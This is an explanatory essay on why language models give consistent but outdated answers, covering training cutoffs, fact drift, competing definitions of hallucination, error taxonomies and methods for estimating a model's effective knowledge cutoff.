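# Why a language model can be consistent and still wrong: outdated training data and a changing world

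## How can an answer be consistent and still be false?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. It can answer questions about law, sport or medicine because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, most of which describes the world as it was at the time of writing. The world has changed since, so the model may give an outdated answer, one that was once correct but no longer is, such as the name of a former minister or a drug dose that doctors have since revised. Such an answer may be consistent with everything else the model outputs, the documents a user supplied and the text the model learned from, and still be false.

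### Where a model's facts come from

Developers train a language model on a corpus of text that includes web pages, books, news articles and computer code. Training software gives the model a stretch of this text, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this process a huge number of times. No step checks whether the text is true, so training makes a claim in the corpus more probable whether it is true today, used to be true or was never true. Models also learn facts in proportion to how often those facts appear in the corpus, a finding that *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) adopts from earlier work.

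Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. It is more like a set of tendencies than a file of dated entries. After the words "The capital of Peru is", the weights make "Lima" very probable. They make the name of Peru's president probable in the same way, but that name becomes the wrong answer when Peru gets a new president.

A language model's cutoff is the date on which its training data ends. Developers report a single date, though a model's knowledge of a given subject may stop earlier. Training a large model is expensive, so developers do it rarely, and the weights don't change in between. As Dhingra, Cole and colleagues wrote in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), "Many facts come with an expiration date", but most models learn from text collected at one moment.

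A model also draws on its context, which is the text it receives when answering (instructions, the conversation so far and any documents). In retrieval, software fetches documents from the web or a database and adds them to the context. The model can then use facts from after its cutoff without any change to its weights.

A model's answers can depend heavily on the documents it searches. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) tested this with 82 world leadership posts whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. One model answered questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", first using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then a 2018 copy, with its weights unchanged. With the 2016 copy, 70% of its answers were correct for 2016, but only 4% were correct for 2018. With the 2018 copy, 68% were correct for 2018.

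### Four things an answer can agree with

An answer can be consistent with different things. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, gives an example that helps to distinguish them. A user asks a model with a cutoff of September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics. The model answers that they took place in Tokyo, from 23 July to 8 August 2021. That was correct at the cutoff but became false in the summer of 2024, when Paris held the Games. Suppose now that the user asks the question in December 2026 and also pastes in a sports article from 2022.

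| "Tokyo" compared with | How to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's other statements | Ask again in different words | Agrees: the reply is Tokyo each time |
| The context | Read the 2022 article | Agrees: Tokyo is the latest host in it |
| The training corpus | Search text from the two years before the cutoff | Agrees: Tokyo is the latest host there too |
| The world in December 2026 | Look up the record of past Games | Disagrees: the answer is Paris |

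An answer is faithful when it agrees with a named source, which may be the context or the corpus. It is factual when it agrees with the world at the time the question is about. Bang and colleagues point out a practical difference between these two standards. A developer can judge faithfulness with materials inside the system, whereas factuality needs an outside authority, and people may disagree about which authority to trust. (Researchers also dispute whether the word "hallucination" should cover an answer that is faithful and out of date.)

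Consistency among a model's statements is an attractive goal because anyone can test it without knowing the right answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models directly for consistency across related questions, and they list confident but incorrect responses among the failures this would address. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports models that put the same event on different dates. If a model answers "Tokyo" to one phrasing of a question and "Paris" to another, a consistency check shows that at least one answer must be wrong. But if the model answers "Tokyo" to every phrasing, the check finds no conflict, even if that answer is out of date. Training for consistency could also settle a wavering model on the old answer as easily as on the new one, because the method only compares the model's answers with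 each other.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether consistent models are also reliable. For 491 concepts, they asked ten leading models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of the concept, and then asked the same model whether its output had that property. Separately, they measured how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in benchmark scores. This makes self-agreement a poor measure of truth, although the study bears only indirectly on outdated answers because it tests concepts like myocardial infarction and excludes one-off facts.

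Likewise, an answer can agree with the text a model is given and still be false. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (2024) describes a database that contains a sentence naming Queen Elizabeth II as head of state. The software later adds an article about her death without removing the older sentence. A search about Scotland's head of state may then return the older sentence, and a model that follows it gives a false answer.

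### Facts whose answer depends on the date

It helps to write a fact as a question whose correct answer depends on time. Let f be the question, t a date, and a(f, t) the answer that is correct on that date. Then:

a(latest Summer Olympics, September 2023) = Tokyo

a(latest Summer Olympics, December 2026) = Paris

Both lines are true and will stay true, but the date a person means when asking about the "latest" Games changes over time. Someone who asks in 2026 which Games were the latest in September 2023 should still get "Tokyo".

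The notation follows Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, who built 3,511 questions from the dated histories in Wikidata, a public database of facts. For a given model, they call a fact drifted when

a(f, cutoff) ≠ a(f, now).

Drift therefore depends on both the fact and the model's training cutoff. The Olympics question has drifted for a model with a September 2023 cutoff, but not for one whose training data runs to the end of 2024. The drift label does not depend on whether the model ever learned the old answer.

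The definition compares only two dates, not what happened between them, so old information sometimes gives a right answer. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues noted this in *FreshLLMs* (2023). When they were writing, the series "Succession" had won the most recent Emmy for best drama, and it had also won in 2020. A model trained in 2021 could have named it correctly without any information about the later award.

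Facts change at very different speeds. Vu and colleagues sorted questions by how long an answer usually lasts:

- Never-changing: which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping (corgis).
- Slow-changing, over several years: how many vehicle models Tesla offers (five, when they wrote).
- Fast-changing, within a year or less: which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board-game prize.

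*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions into two classes, evergreen and mutable, and notes that some changes are much easier to foresee than others. The host of the next Winter Olympics changes on a schedule, and a minister's name changes now and then. Few people could have predicted when the largest economy in Africa would change from Nigeria, the answer in a 2020 dataset, to South Africa, the answer by 2025. The paper's own list is now out of date, because it gives Milan as the 2025 answer for the next Winter Olympics, and those Games took place in February 2026.

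Even sorting questions by whether their answers change can depend on current knowledge. The number of books an author has written may grow during the author's life but is fixed after death, so a program that sorts such questions needs correct information about whether the author is alive. Pletenev and colleagues found that their own classifier made mistakes of this kind about living people.

If a fact has a constant chance u of changing each year, the chance that it stays the same for n years after the cutoff is (1 − u)ⁿ. If u is 20%, about half of such facts will have changed at least once after three years. Real facts change less evenly, since elections and tournaments follow calendars, but many will change over the years a model is in use.

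### What follows from one old premise

Suppose a user asks the model in the Olympics example which city hosts next, and the model reasons correctly from its earlier answer, "Tokyo". Text from before September 2023 repeatedly gives Paris as the host after Tokyo, so the model concludes that the next host is Paris. The inference is valid, but the conclusion is false because the next Summer Games are in Los Angeles in 2028, as the International Olympic Committee's announcement *LA28 unveils “Stars Align” as official slogan of 2028 Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2026) confirms.

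The user then asks how long ago the last Summer Games were. If the context contains today's date, the model subtracts 2021 from 2026 and gets five years, but the correct answer is two. A five-year gap also conflicts with the Games' four-year schedule. The model could resolve that conflict by concluding that the organisers had postponed the Paris Games, which would make its statements consistent but add another false one.

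A second error may make the model's answer right by coincidence. If the model also treats 2023 as the current year, it subtracts 2021 from 2023 and correctly answers "two years".

These conclusions support one another. Checking "the next host is Paris" against "the latest host was Tokyo" shows a match, because both came from the same premise. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on long data-analysis tasks, uses the term "cascade error" for a step that is sound in itself and wrong only because it inherited a wrong input. A step counts as a cascade error if correcting the input makes it come out right, or nearly so. The subtraction meets this test, because the same method gives two years when 2024 replaces 2021.

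Checking each step separately does not help much. *THOR* (2026), a paper on questions that take several steps to answer, describes a chain whose first step confuses a book's author with Peter Jackson, who is connected to the film. The next step correctly finds Jackson's education. A checker that tests only whether the evidence supports that step will approve it.

Outdated premises also produce consistent but false answers to questions about public office. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Where was the spouse of the current UK Prime Minister born?" Its data, from September 2025, list Keir Starmer as Prime Minister. A model whose weights still favour Rishi Sunak will pick the wrong spouse but may well give that person's birthplace correctly. Questions in this part of the test depend on four facts on average. If each of four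 facts independently had a 90% chance of being current, all four would be current only about 66% of the time.

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected such cases from real events by comparing copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. They built 1,868 chains of linked facts in which a single change, such as a new head of government, altered the final answer. A person who hears of a new prime minister usually works out that the prime minister's spouse is now a different person too. A model can't draw the new conclusion without the new premise, but Feng and colleagues found that models sometimes scored worse when given the correct facts in the context than when given none.

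### Errors of other kinds

Bang and colleagues use variations on the Olympics question to show that other false or unfaithful answers can look much the same. The answer "Cape Town" is a confabulation, an invented answer that was never correct, because Cape Town has never hosted the Games. Another of their examples is a fluent description of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

Misreading a source is a different fault. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and a user who asks where the Games were held according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" gets the question wrong, even though the Games really were held there.

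A model may also repeat something that was already false when its author wrote it, such as a newspaper's misprint or a popular myth. Such an error closely resembles an outdated answer because the corpus supports both. However, an outdated answer equals a(f, s) for some earlier date s, whereas a myth does not equal a(f, s) for any date.

Elbadry and colleagues apply this historical test with a football team. A coached it until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from 2023 onwards. If a model with a 2022 cutoff is asked who coaches the team in 2026, the correct answer is C. B was correct at the cutoff, and A was correct earlier but had left by then. D, who never had the job, counts as a confabulation. The researchers caution that an answer may match nobody on the list because the list is incomplete. A model can also mix facts. One that has learned about both Games might answer "Tokyo, in 2024",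 which was never true, although each half comes from a true fact.

Le draws a similar line between a poor copy of something still true and "a faithful version of something no longer true". The setting is a series of models, each of which learns partly from fresh human text and partly from the output of the model before it. Let φ be the chance that the fresh text supplies a given fact, and u the chance that the fact changes between one model and the next. If copying is perfect, the share of facts that the series has right settles at

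φ / (1 − (1 − φ)(1 − u)).

If nothing changes, u is 0 and the share is 100%. With φ at 50% and u at 10%, the share is about 91%, and none of the missing 9% is caused by bad copying. Le also trained a small model, OPT-125m, over successive generations on 2,000 fictional facts that changed at a set rate. The model was less accurate and gave more outdated answers when the facts changed faster.

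## Is an outdated answer a hallucination?

Researchers disagree about whether an outdated answer is a hallucination, mainly because they compare answers with different things. The word came into use in work on machine translation and summarisation, where it meant content that the source text did not support, even if it was true. People now ask chatbots questions without supplying a source text, so researchers have had to choose another standard. Some chose the real world, which an outdated answer contradicts, and others chose the model's training text, which it may match.

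### The training data or the world

Bang and colleagues recognise two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the context, such as a summary that changes a figure in the article. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the context neither supports nor refutes it. They treat factuality separately, so an answer that matches the training data and is wrong only because the world has since changed is unfactual but not a hallucination. They classify the "Tokyo" answer about the Olympics this way.

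Two widely cited surveys count answers that don't match the world as hallucinations. One of them, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), separates factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. The first kind contradicts real-world facts or can't be verified, and the second departs from the user's instructions, the context or the model's own reasoning. The survey discusses outdated answers among the causes of hallucination. When a question goes beyond what a model has learned, the model may make up an answer or give one that used to be right.

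The survey by Huang and colleagues puts outdated answers and invented ones under the same heading, but its example shows only an invented one. A user asks who will be the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election, and the model replies that Michelle Obama has announced her candidacy and is leading in the polls, which was never true. "Joe Biden" would have been an outdated answer, because he was running until he withdrew in July 2024.

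Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, describe three kinds of conflict: with the user's input, with the model's earlier output, and with established world knowledge. An outdated answer conflicts with world knowledge. In one example, a user asks about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league. The model's reply first names Adam Silver, the commissioner at the time, but later refers to his predecessor, Stern. Zhang and colleagues class this as a conflict with the model's earlier output. If the model had named Stern throughout, its outdated reply would have conflicted only with world knowledge.

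Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, add the condition that a wrong answer counts as a hallucination only if the model expresses no uncertainty. A flat "Tokyo" would count, while "I'm not sure, but maybe Tokyo" would not. They also examined papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Hallucination rates from two papers may therefore be based on different kinds of errors.

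### Choosing a standard explicitly

If a developer reports that a method "reduces hallucinations by 40%", what has the developer measured? Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, raise this question and propose a general definition that leaves the standard open. Anyone who wants to measure hallucination must first specify four things:

- **A reference world, W**, which determines what counts as true. It can be a document, a database or the position in a game of chess. Formally, W = (S, H, R). S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible interaction histories (instructions and earlier messages, for example), and R is the set of rules about which combinations are possible.
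- **A view function, V**, which selects the part of W that is relevant to an input x and visible to the model. When a user asks a factual question without supplying documents, this part is empty and the model must rely on its weights.
- **A conflict policy, P**, which settles disagreements between sources. One possible policy is that documents override the model's memory.
- **A truth function, T**, which labels each claim c as true, false or unknown, given W and P.

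The evaluator then splits the model's output y into a set of separate claims, C(y). The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false:

y hallucinates ⇔ there is a claim c in C(y) for which T(x, c) = false.

Claims with the label "unknown" do not count as hallucinations. In one example, a model summarises an article about a company that missed its revenue forecast. The summary gives the right revenue but states that the company exceeded expectations. The article is the reference world, so the claim about expectations is false and the summary contains a hallucination.

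Under the definition, the same outdated answer can count as a hallucination or not, depending on the choice of W. In the earlier football example from Elbadry and colleagues, coach B replaced A in 2020 and C replaced B in 2023. In 2026, a user asks a model with a 2022 cutoff who coaches the team, and it answers "B". The table compares this answer with the correct one, "C", under three choices of W. In the first, the user also supplies a 2021 match report that names B as coach.

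| Reference world W | What the model can see (V) | Conflict policy P | "B" | "C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 match report | The report | The report overrides everything else | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| The training corpus, up to 2022 | No documents | The newest text in the corpus prevails | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| The world in 2026 | No documents | The world overrides the model's memory | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |

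"C" counts as a hallucination when checked against either the match report or the corpus, because both name B and a rule in R allows a team only one head coach at a time. Bang and colleagues accept that a hallucination can be factual, though this may look absurd. Calling "C" a hallucination is reasonable if the user asked for a summary of the report, but unhelpful if the user wanted to know who coaches the team.

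The policy for handling conflicts in the training data can also change whether an answer counts as a hallucination. Suppose older articles in the corpus name A and newer ones name B. If the newest text prevails, "A" is a hallucination. Bang and colleagues use a more lenient policy, under which an answer is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Under that policy, "A" is not a hallucination, although the team had replaced A two years before the model's cutoff. A corpus gathered over many years will support several successive answers to the same question, so almost no answer that was once correct and widely reported would count as a hallucination under this policy.

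The verdict also depends on exactly what the model has claimed. If the user asks "Who coaches the team in 2026?", the answer "B" is a claim about 2026, which text from 2022 cannot confirm. If the corpus is the reference world, Liu and colleagues would label this claim "unknown", so it would not be a hallucination. Bang and colleagues' verdict is less clear, because "B" fits both a cause of hallucination that they list and an exemption that they make. They list questions that require up-to-date knowledge among the causes of extrinsic hallucination, because a model may respond with content that its training data do not support. But they also exempt answers that match the training data and have gone out of date.

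Liu and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended questions lack a complete reference world. They recommend using a limited source with a fixed version, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a known date, and leave reference worlds that change over time to future work. Whether an outdated answer counts as a hallucination then depends on the date of the copy. For example, "B" is true according to an accurate copy from 2022 but false according to one from 2024.

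### Do the two faults need different remedies?

Bang and colleagues have a practical reason for separating hallucination from factuality. A model that declines to answer when it lacks information will make up fewer answers, but declining doesn't give it any new information. Correcting an outdated answer requires new information, which retrieval can supply. If one score covered both faults, a developer couldn't tell from it which remedy to try.

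Their own test results show how much refusal can achieve. They generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and put them to 13 models, including two 2024 models of the same size from Meta:

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 37% | 50% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 18% | 40% |
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 30% | 40% |

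The third row is calculated from the first two. Llama 3.1 answered 48% of the questions and got 37% of those wrong, so it gave wrong answers to 18% of all the questions. It gave less than half as many wrong answers as Llama 3.3, but also fewer correct ones. The models differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled test of refusal. Liu and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary program that fills in web forms and fails to detect a page's "Submit" button. If the program reports that it is unsure how to continue, it avoids a false statement, but the form is still not submitted.

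However, some remedies work for both outdated and invented answers. A model could avoid both by declining to name the coach because the job may have changed hands. Retrieval can supply a fact that the model never learned as easily as one that has changed. Bang and colleagues themselves expect that reducing hallucination will improve factuality overall.

The choice of remedy depends more directly on whether the model can already produce the correct answer. Kim and colleagues tested this by asking a model each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and settings but no added hints. If the model answered any version correctly, they called the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's. If the model answered every version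 incorrectly and never expressed uncertainty, they called the error a confabulation.

They applied the test to wrong answers from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions did not invite the models to admit uncertainty, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. Methods that use uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

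This suggests that outdated answers arise in two situations. A model that has learned both B and C may give the current name when the user rephrases the question. A model whose corpus ended before C's appointment needs new information to do so. Kim and colleagues mention knowledge cutoffs as a cause of confabulation. Bang and colleagues' distinction does not separate the two situations, because the training data support "B" in both. The percentages may not apply to outdated answers, though, because the questions came from general-knowledge tests rather than from recently changed facts.

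Users want information that is correct now. Someone who asks who coaches a team wants the current coach, and someone who asks about a drug dose wants the one doctors now recommend. Neither can see the training data, and an old dose is no safer if the model learned it accurately. Kim and colleagues consider confident errors more dangerous because they give the reader no reason to check the answer. The current state of the world is therefore the better standard for judging whether people can rely on a model. Comparing its answers with the training data, where possible, is more useful for finding out why it went wrong.

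### Checking an answer against the training data

Many developers do not publish their training data, so Bang and colleagues assumed that most advanced models had learned from Wikipedia. They also asked models about things that do not exist, such as a printer from an invented brand, to test how the models respond when they have no information.

This approach suits invented answers better than outdated ones. The Wikipedia page that supplies a test question may have changed since the model learned from it. A model that accurately repeats the older version would then get a worse hallucination score, even though its answer isn't a hallucination under the definition.

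Comparing a model's statements with its training data is easier when the data are public. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, generally count a false statement as a hallucination only if the training data do not support it. They studied differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single example can affect a model. Their starting model, GPT-J 6B, was trained on The Pile, a public collection that contains nothing from after 2020. They could therefore train it further on newer Wikipedia articles, knowing that those articles were not in its original training data.

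Five graduate students then rated a sample of the models' claims separately for whether each was true and whether the source article supported it. Among the texts that had scored poorly on an automatic accuracy test, claims from the private and ordinary models had almost the same average score for truth (0.17 and 0.18), but the private model scored much lower for support (0.09, compared with 0.19 for the ordinary model). In this small sample, whether the private model looked worse depended on whether its claims were judged by truth or by support.

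Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, use both standards in sequence. They first identify statements that conflict with established knowledge or with the context, and call these hallucinations. They then search training text for a possible origin and sort the errors into three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data.
- **Type B:** an incorrect fact was in the training data, or the model took a fact out of context.
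- **Type C:** neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one was there.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. In the paper's example, a corpus may include news articles that correctly give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and conspiracy websites that give it as Kenya. A corpus that contains both an old and a new answer can produce the same combination, but the old articles were true when written, and the error is to present them as current.

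The researchers applied this method to code in which eight models had imported software packages that the official Python index did not list. Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of the missing package names appeared in the text the researchers searched. They read some of the matching documents and found names that belonged to a programmer's own files, to functions inside other packages, or to deprecated packages, which developers no longer recommend. A model that imports a deprecated package may be giving an outdated answer rather than inventing one. By contrast, when models were wrong about where US senators had studied, the text often contained the correct information (Type A).

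Only one of the eight models, OLMo, had public training data. For the others, Ravichander and colleagues searched public web collections that resemble what the developers might have used. A match in such a collection shows where a name could have come from, but not that the model learned it there.

### Five labels for answers about changing facts

Elbadry and colleagues avoid searching a corpus altogether. They use a dated list of everyone who has held a position, together with the model's cutoff, to sort answers under five main labels. Their examples come from Llama-2, for which they use a cutoff of September 2022:

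- **Stable-correct:** the fact has not changed since the cutoff, and the answer is right. The model named Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014.
- **Anachronism:** the fact has not changed since the cutoff, but the model names someone whose time in the position ended before then. It named Toshiba as the owner of Dynabook in 2020, when the owner was Sharp.
- **Stale-recall:** the fact has changed since the cutoff, and the model names someone who had already left by the cutoff. It named Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026.
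- **Obsolete-current:** the fact has changed since the cutoff, and the model names the person who held the position at the cutoff. It named Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Shapiro.
- **Confabulation:** the fact has changed since the cutoff, and the answer matches nobody on the list. It named Bilić as the coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026.

The football team example shows how the cutoff affects the label. The table adds the error types from Ravichander and colleagues, assuming the corpus accurately reports every appointment up to the cutoff.

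| Model's cutoff | Answer in 2026 | Label | Outdated? | Error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | C | Stable-correct | No | None |
| 2024 | A or B | Anachronism | Yes | A and B |
| 2022 | A | Stale-recall | Yes | B |
| 2022 | B | Obsolete-current | Yes | B |
| 2022 | D, who never had the job | Confabulation | No | C |

Anachronism, stale-recall and obsolete-current all describe outdated answers, but they point to different faults. "B" is the best answer the training data of the model with a 2022 cutoff could support, while "A" from the same model was already wrong at the cutoff. The model with a 2024 cutoff could have learned about C but still named a predecessor. The error types capture only part of this because stale-recall and obsolete-current both fall under Type B, along with myths that were never true.

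The word "confabulation" can cause confusion here because researchers use it differently. If the model with a 2022 cutoff answers "B" however the user phrases the question, Kim and colleagues would call the answer a confabulation. Elbadry and colleagues would call it "obsolete-current" and use "confabulation" for names that match nobody on the list. They warn that the model may not have invented even those names, because the software may have failed to recognise a different spelling.

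They applied the labels to answers from six models, each with at most 9 billion weights. For facts that had changed since the cutoff, 850 wrong answers named an earlier holder (454 stale-recall and 396 obsolete-current), while 2,139 matched nobody on the list. There were 1,903 anachronisms, more than the stale-recall and obsolete-current answers combined. Some came from questions about past years, where the label can also cover a person who took over later. But many of the questions concerned recent years, so a training cutoff is unlikely to explain every outdated answer.

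## How recent is a model's knowledge?

The labels above depend on a single cutoff date for each model, as if it knew everything up to that day and nothing afterwards. But a model may have learned a 2019 version of a page from data its developer collected in 2023, and it may know very little about the last few months before its cutoff.

### The dates developers report

Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its current models (Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. The table shows the age of the knowledge in three models from 2026. Where the developer names only a month, the age is counted from the end of that month. The release dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

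| Model | Reported cutoff | Released | Age at release | Age on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months | 10 months |

The models' knowledge will keep getting older as long as people use them. Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its knowledge will be 14 months old. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a similar earliest retirement date for that model on Amazon's service, 16 months after its cutoff. If a fact has a 20% chance of changing each year, as in the earlier calculation, the chance that it changes at least once in 16 months is about 26%.

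Cheaper models sometimes have much older knowledge. In September 2026, Anthropic's line-up included Fable 5.1 (with knowledge up to June 2026), Opus 5 (May 2026), Sonnet 5 (January 2026) and Haiku 4.5 (February 2025). A customer who chose Haiku 4.5 for its speed and price got knowledge 16 months older than Fable 5.1's.

Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for its models. The reliable knowledge cutoff is the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and the training data cutoff is the date its training data ends. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025 but considers its knowledge most reliable only through January 2025.

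It is easy to confuse the two dates. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives both:

| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Date on the help page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | August 2025 |

The last column comes from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page that gives one date for each model. The page gives the training data cutoff for Haiku 4.5 and the reliable cutoff for Sonnet 4.6, but describes both as the end of the training data. Sonnet's knowledge is six months newer than Haiku's by either measure, but a reader comparing the page's dates would conclude that it is only one month newer.

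### Matching a model to a version of Wikipedia

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia can have knowledge that best matches a version from years earlier. The paper calls the date of the best-matching version the model's "effective cutoff" for that source. A model can have a different effective cutoff for each source. In the paper's example, someone asks for tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff of 2023, without realising that the model's knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

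To measure effective cutoffs, the researchers took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages and downloaded a version of each page for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then calculated the perplexity of each version, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If it gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A text that closely resembles the training data usually has a low perplexity.

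In the earlier example, 2021 versions of the football team's Wikipedia page name B as the coach, and 2024 versions name C. A model that learned mostly from the older versions gives "B" a higher probability, so those versions have a slightly lower perplexity. One name makes little difference across the 512 tokens that the researchers used from each page, so they averaged the results for each month across all the pages, after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5%. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. The low point is often broad, so the cutoff is better treated as a range of dates. A sample of 100 pages gave much the same result as the full set, but a sample of 50 gave a less consistent one.

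The method worked well on models with simple training data. GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Pythia all learned from The Pile, which includes three copies of Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020. All three had their lowest perplexity around that month. Perplexity on New York Times articles, grouped by month of publication, rose in early 2020, when the web data in The Pile ended.

RedPajama gave a very different result. Its developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Because the training data are public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. They searched for text that resembled their Wikipedia pages and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the copies came from versions older than 2023, and most of these dated from around mid-2019.

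### How old text gets into new data

Most of those older copies came from Common Crawl, a project that regularly saves a large part of the web. The date of a crawl shows when software collected the pages, which may be much older. Other websites republish Wikipedia articles and may never update them, so a crawl from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia pages from as far back as 2016.

Excluding Wikipedia's own website from the training data does not remove old versions of its articles, because copies remain on other sites. Falcon-RW was trained without the website, but it still had its lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from around January 2020. Adding more crawls makes a model's knowledge only a little more recent, since each crawl contains old pages as well as new ones. OLMo was trained on 20 crawls and RedPajama on five, but OLMo's effective cutoff was only about eight months later,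 in early 2020.

Developers try to remove repeated text (deduplication), but their software often misses copies that differ slightly. Cheng and colleagues found copies that differed only in their citation numbers. The developers of C4, a collection based on an April 2019 crawl, tried to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage, but two documents with the same passage survived because their spacing differed. RedPajama's data even contained some exact duplicates. The March 2023 copy of Wikipedia usually contributed each page once, while older versions of the same page could appear several times.

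Better deduplication doesn't necessarily make a model's knowledge more recent. Cheng and colleagues compared the ordinary Pythia with a version trained on a deduplicated copy of The Pile. Deduplication had removed the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia that The Pile's creators had included on purpose. Older copies from the web then made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text, and the effective cutoff moved earlier. A developer who wants a model to learn the current version of a source may therefore need to repeat that version in the training data.

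### Estimating the cutoff from verb tense

A much simpler test comes from van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave models the words "In [year] there", with different years filled in, and looked at which verb was likely to come next. After "In 1960 there", a model should favour "was". After "In 2045 there", it should favour "will". The implied year is the first year y for which

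p(was or were | y) < p(is, are or will | y).

The test covered 13 base models, which are models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. On average, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years. The effective cutoff from the Wikipedia test differed by 2.71 years. When the researchers added a month to the prompt ("In [year] [month] there"), the average error fell to 0.75 years. The table shows five of the models:

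| Model | End of training data | Lowest perplexity on Wikipedia | Verb tense, with month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | November 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | January 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | April 2023 |
| OLMo2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | January 2024 |
| OLMo2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | January 2029 |

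These averages combine very different results for different models. The Wikipedia test was off by only six months for the five models trained on The Pile, but by about four years on average for the other eight, which were trained on larger amounts of web data. The month-by-month tense test placed OLMo2 7B in 2029, a very large error. Without that model, the test's average error would be less than five months.

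It can be hard to determine when the training data ends. For RedPajama, van Adrichem and colleagues use June 2023, while Cheng and colleagues list January 2023 for the last web crawl and March 2023 for the Wikipedia copy. The tense test's result matches the January date exactly.

### Why the two tests give different dates

The comparison treats RedPajama's mid-2019 result as a four-year error, but Cheng and colleagues wanted to know which version of Wikipedia the model matched best, not when its training data ended. Most of the Wikipedia text in that data was from around mid-2019 or earlier. The tense test comes closer to the latest period the training text discusses. Both results can be right for the same model. OLMo2 1B best matches Wikipedia as it was in October 2018, but it uses the past tense for 2022.

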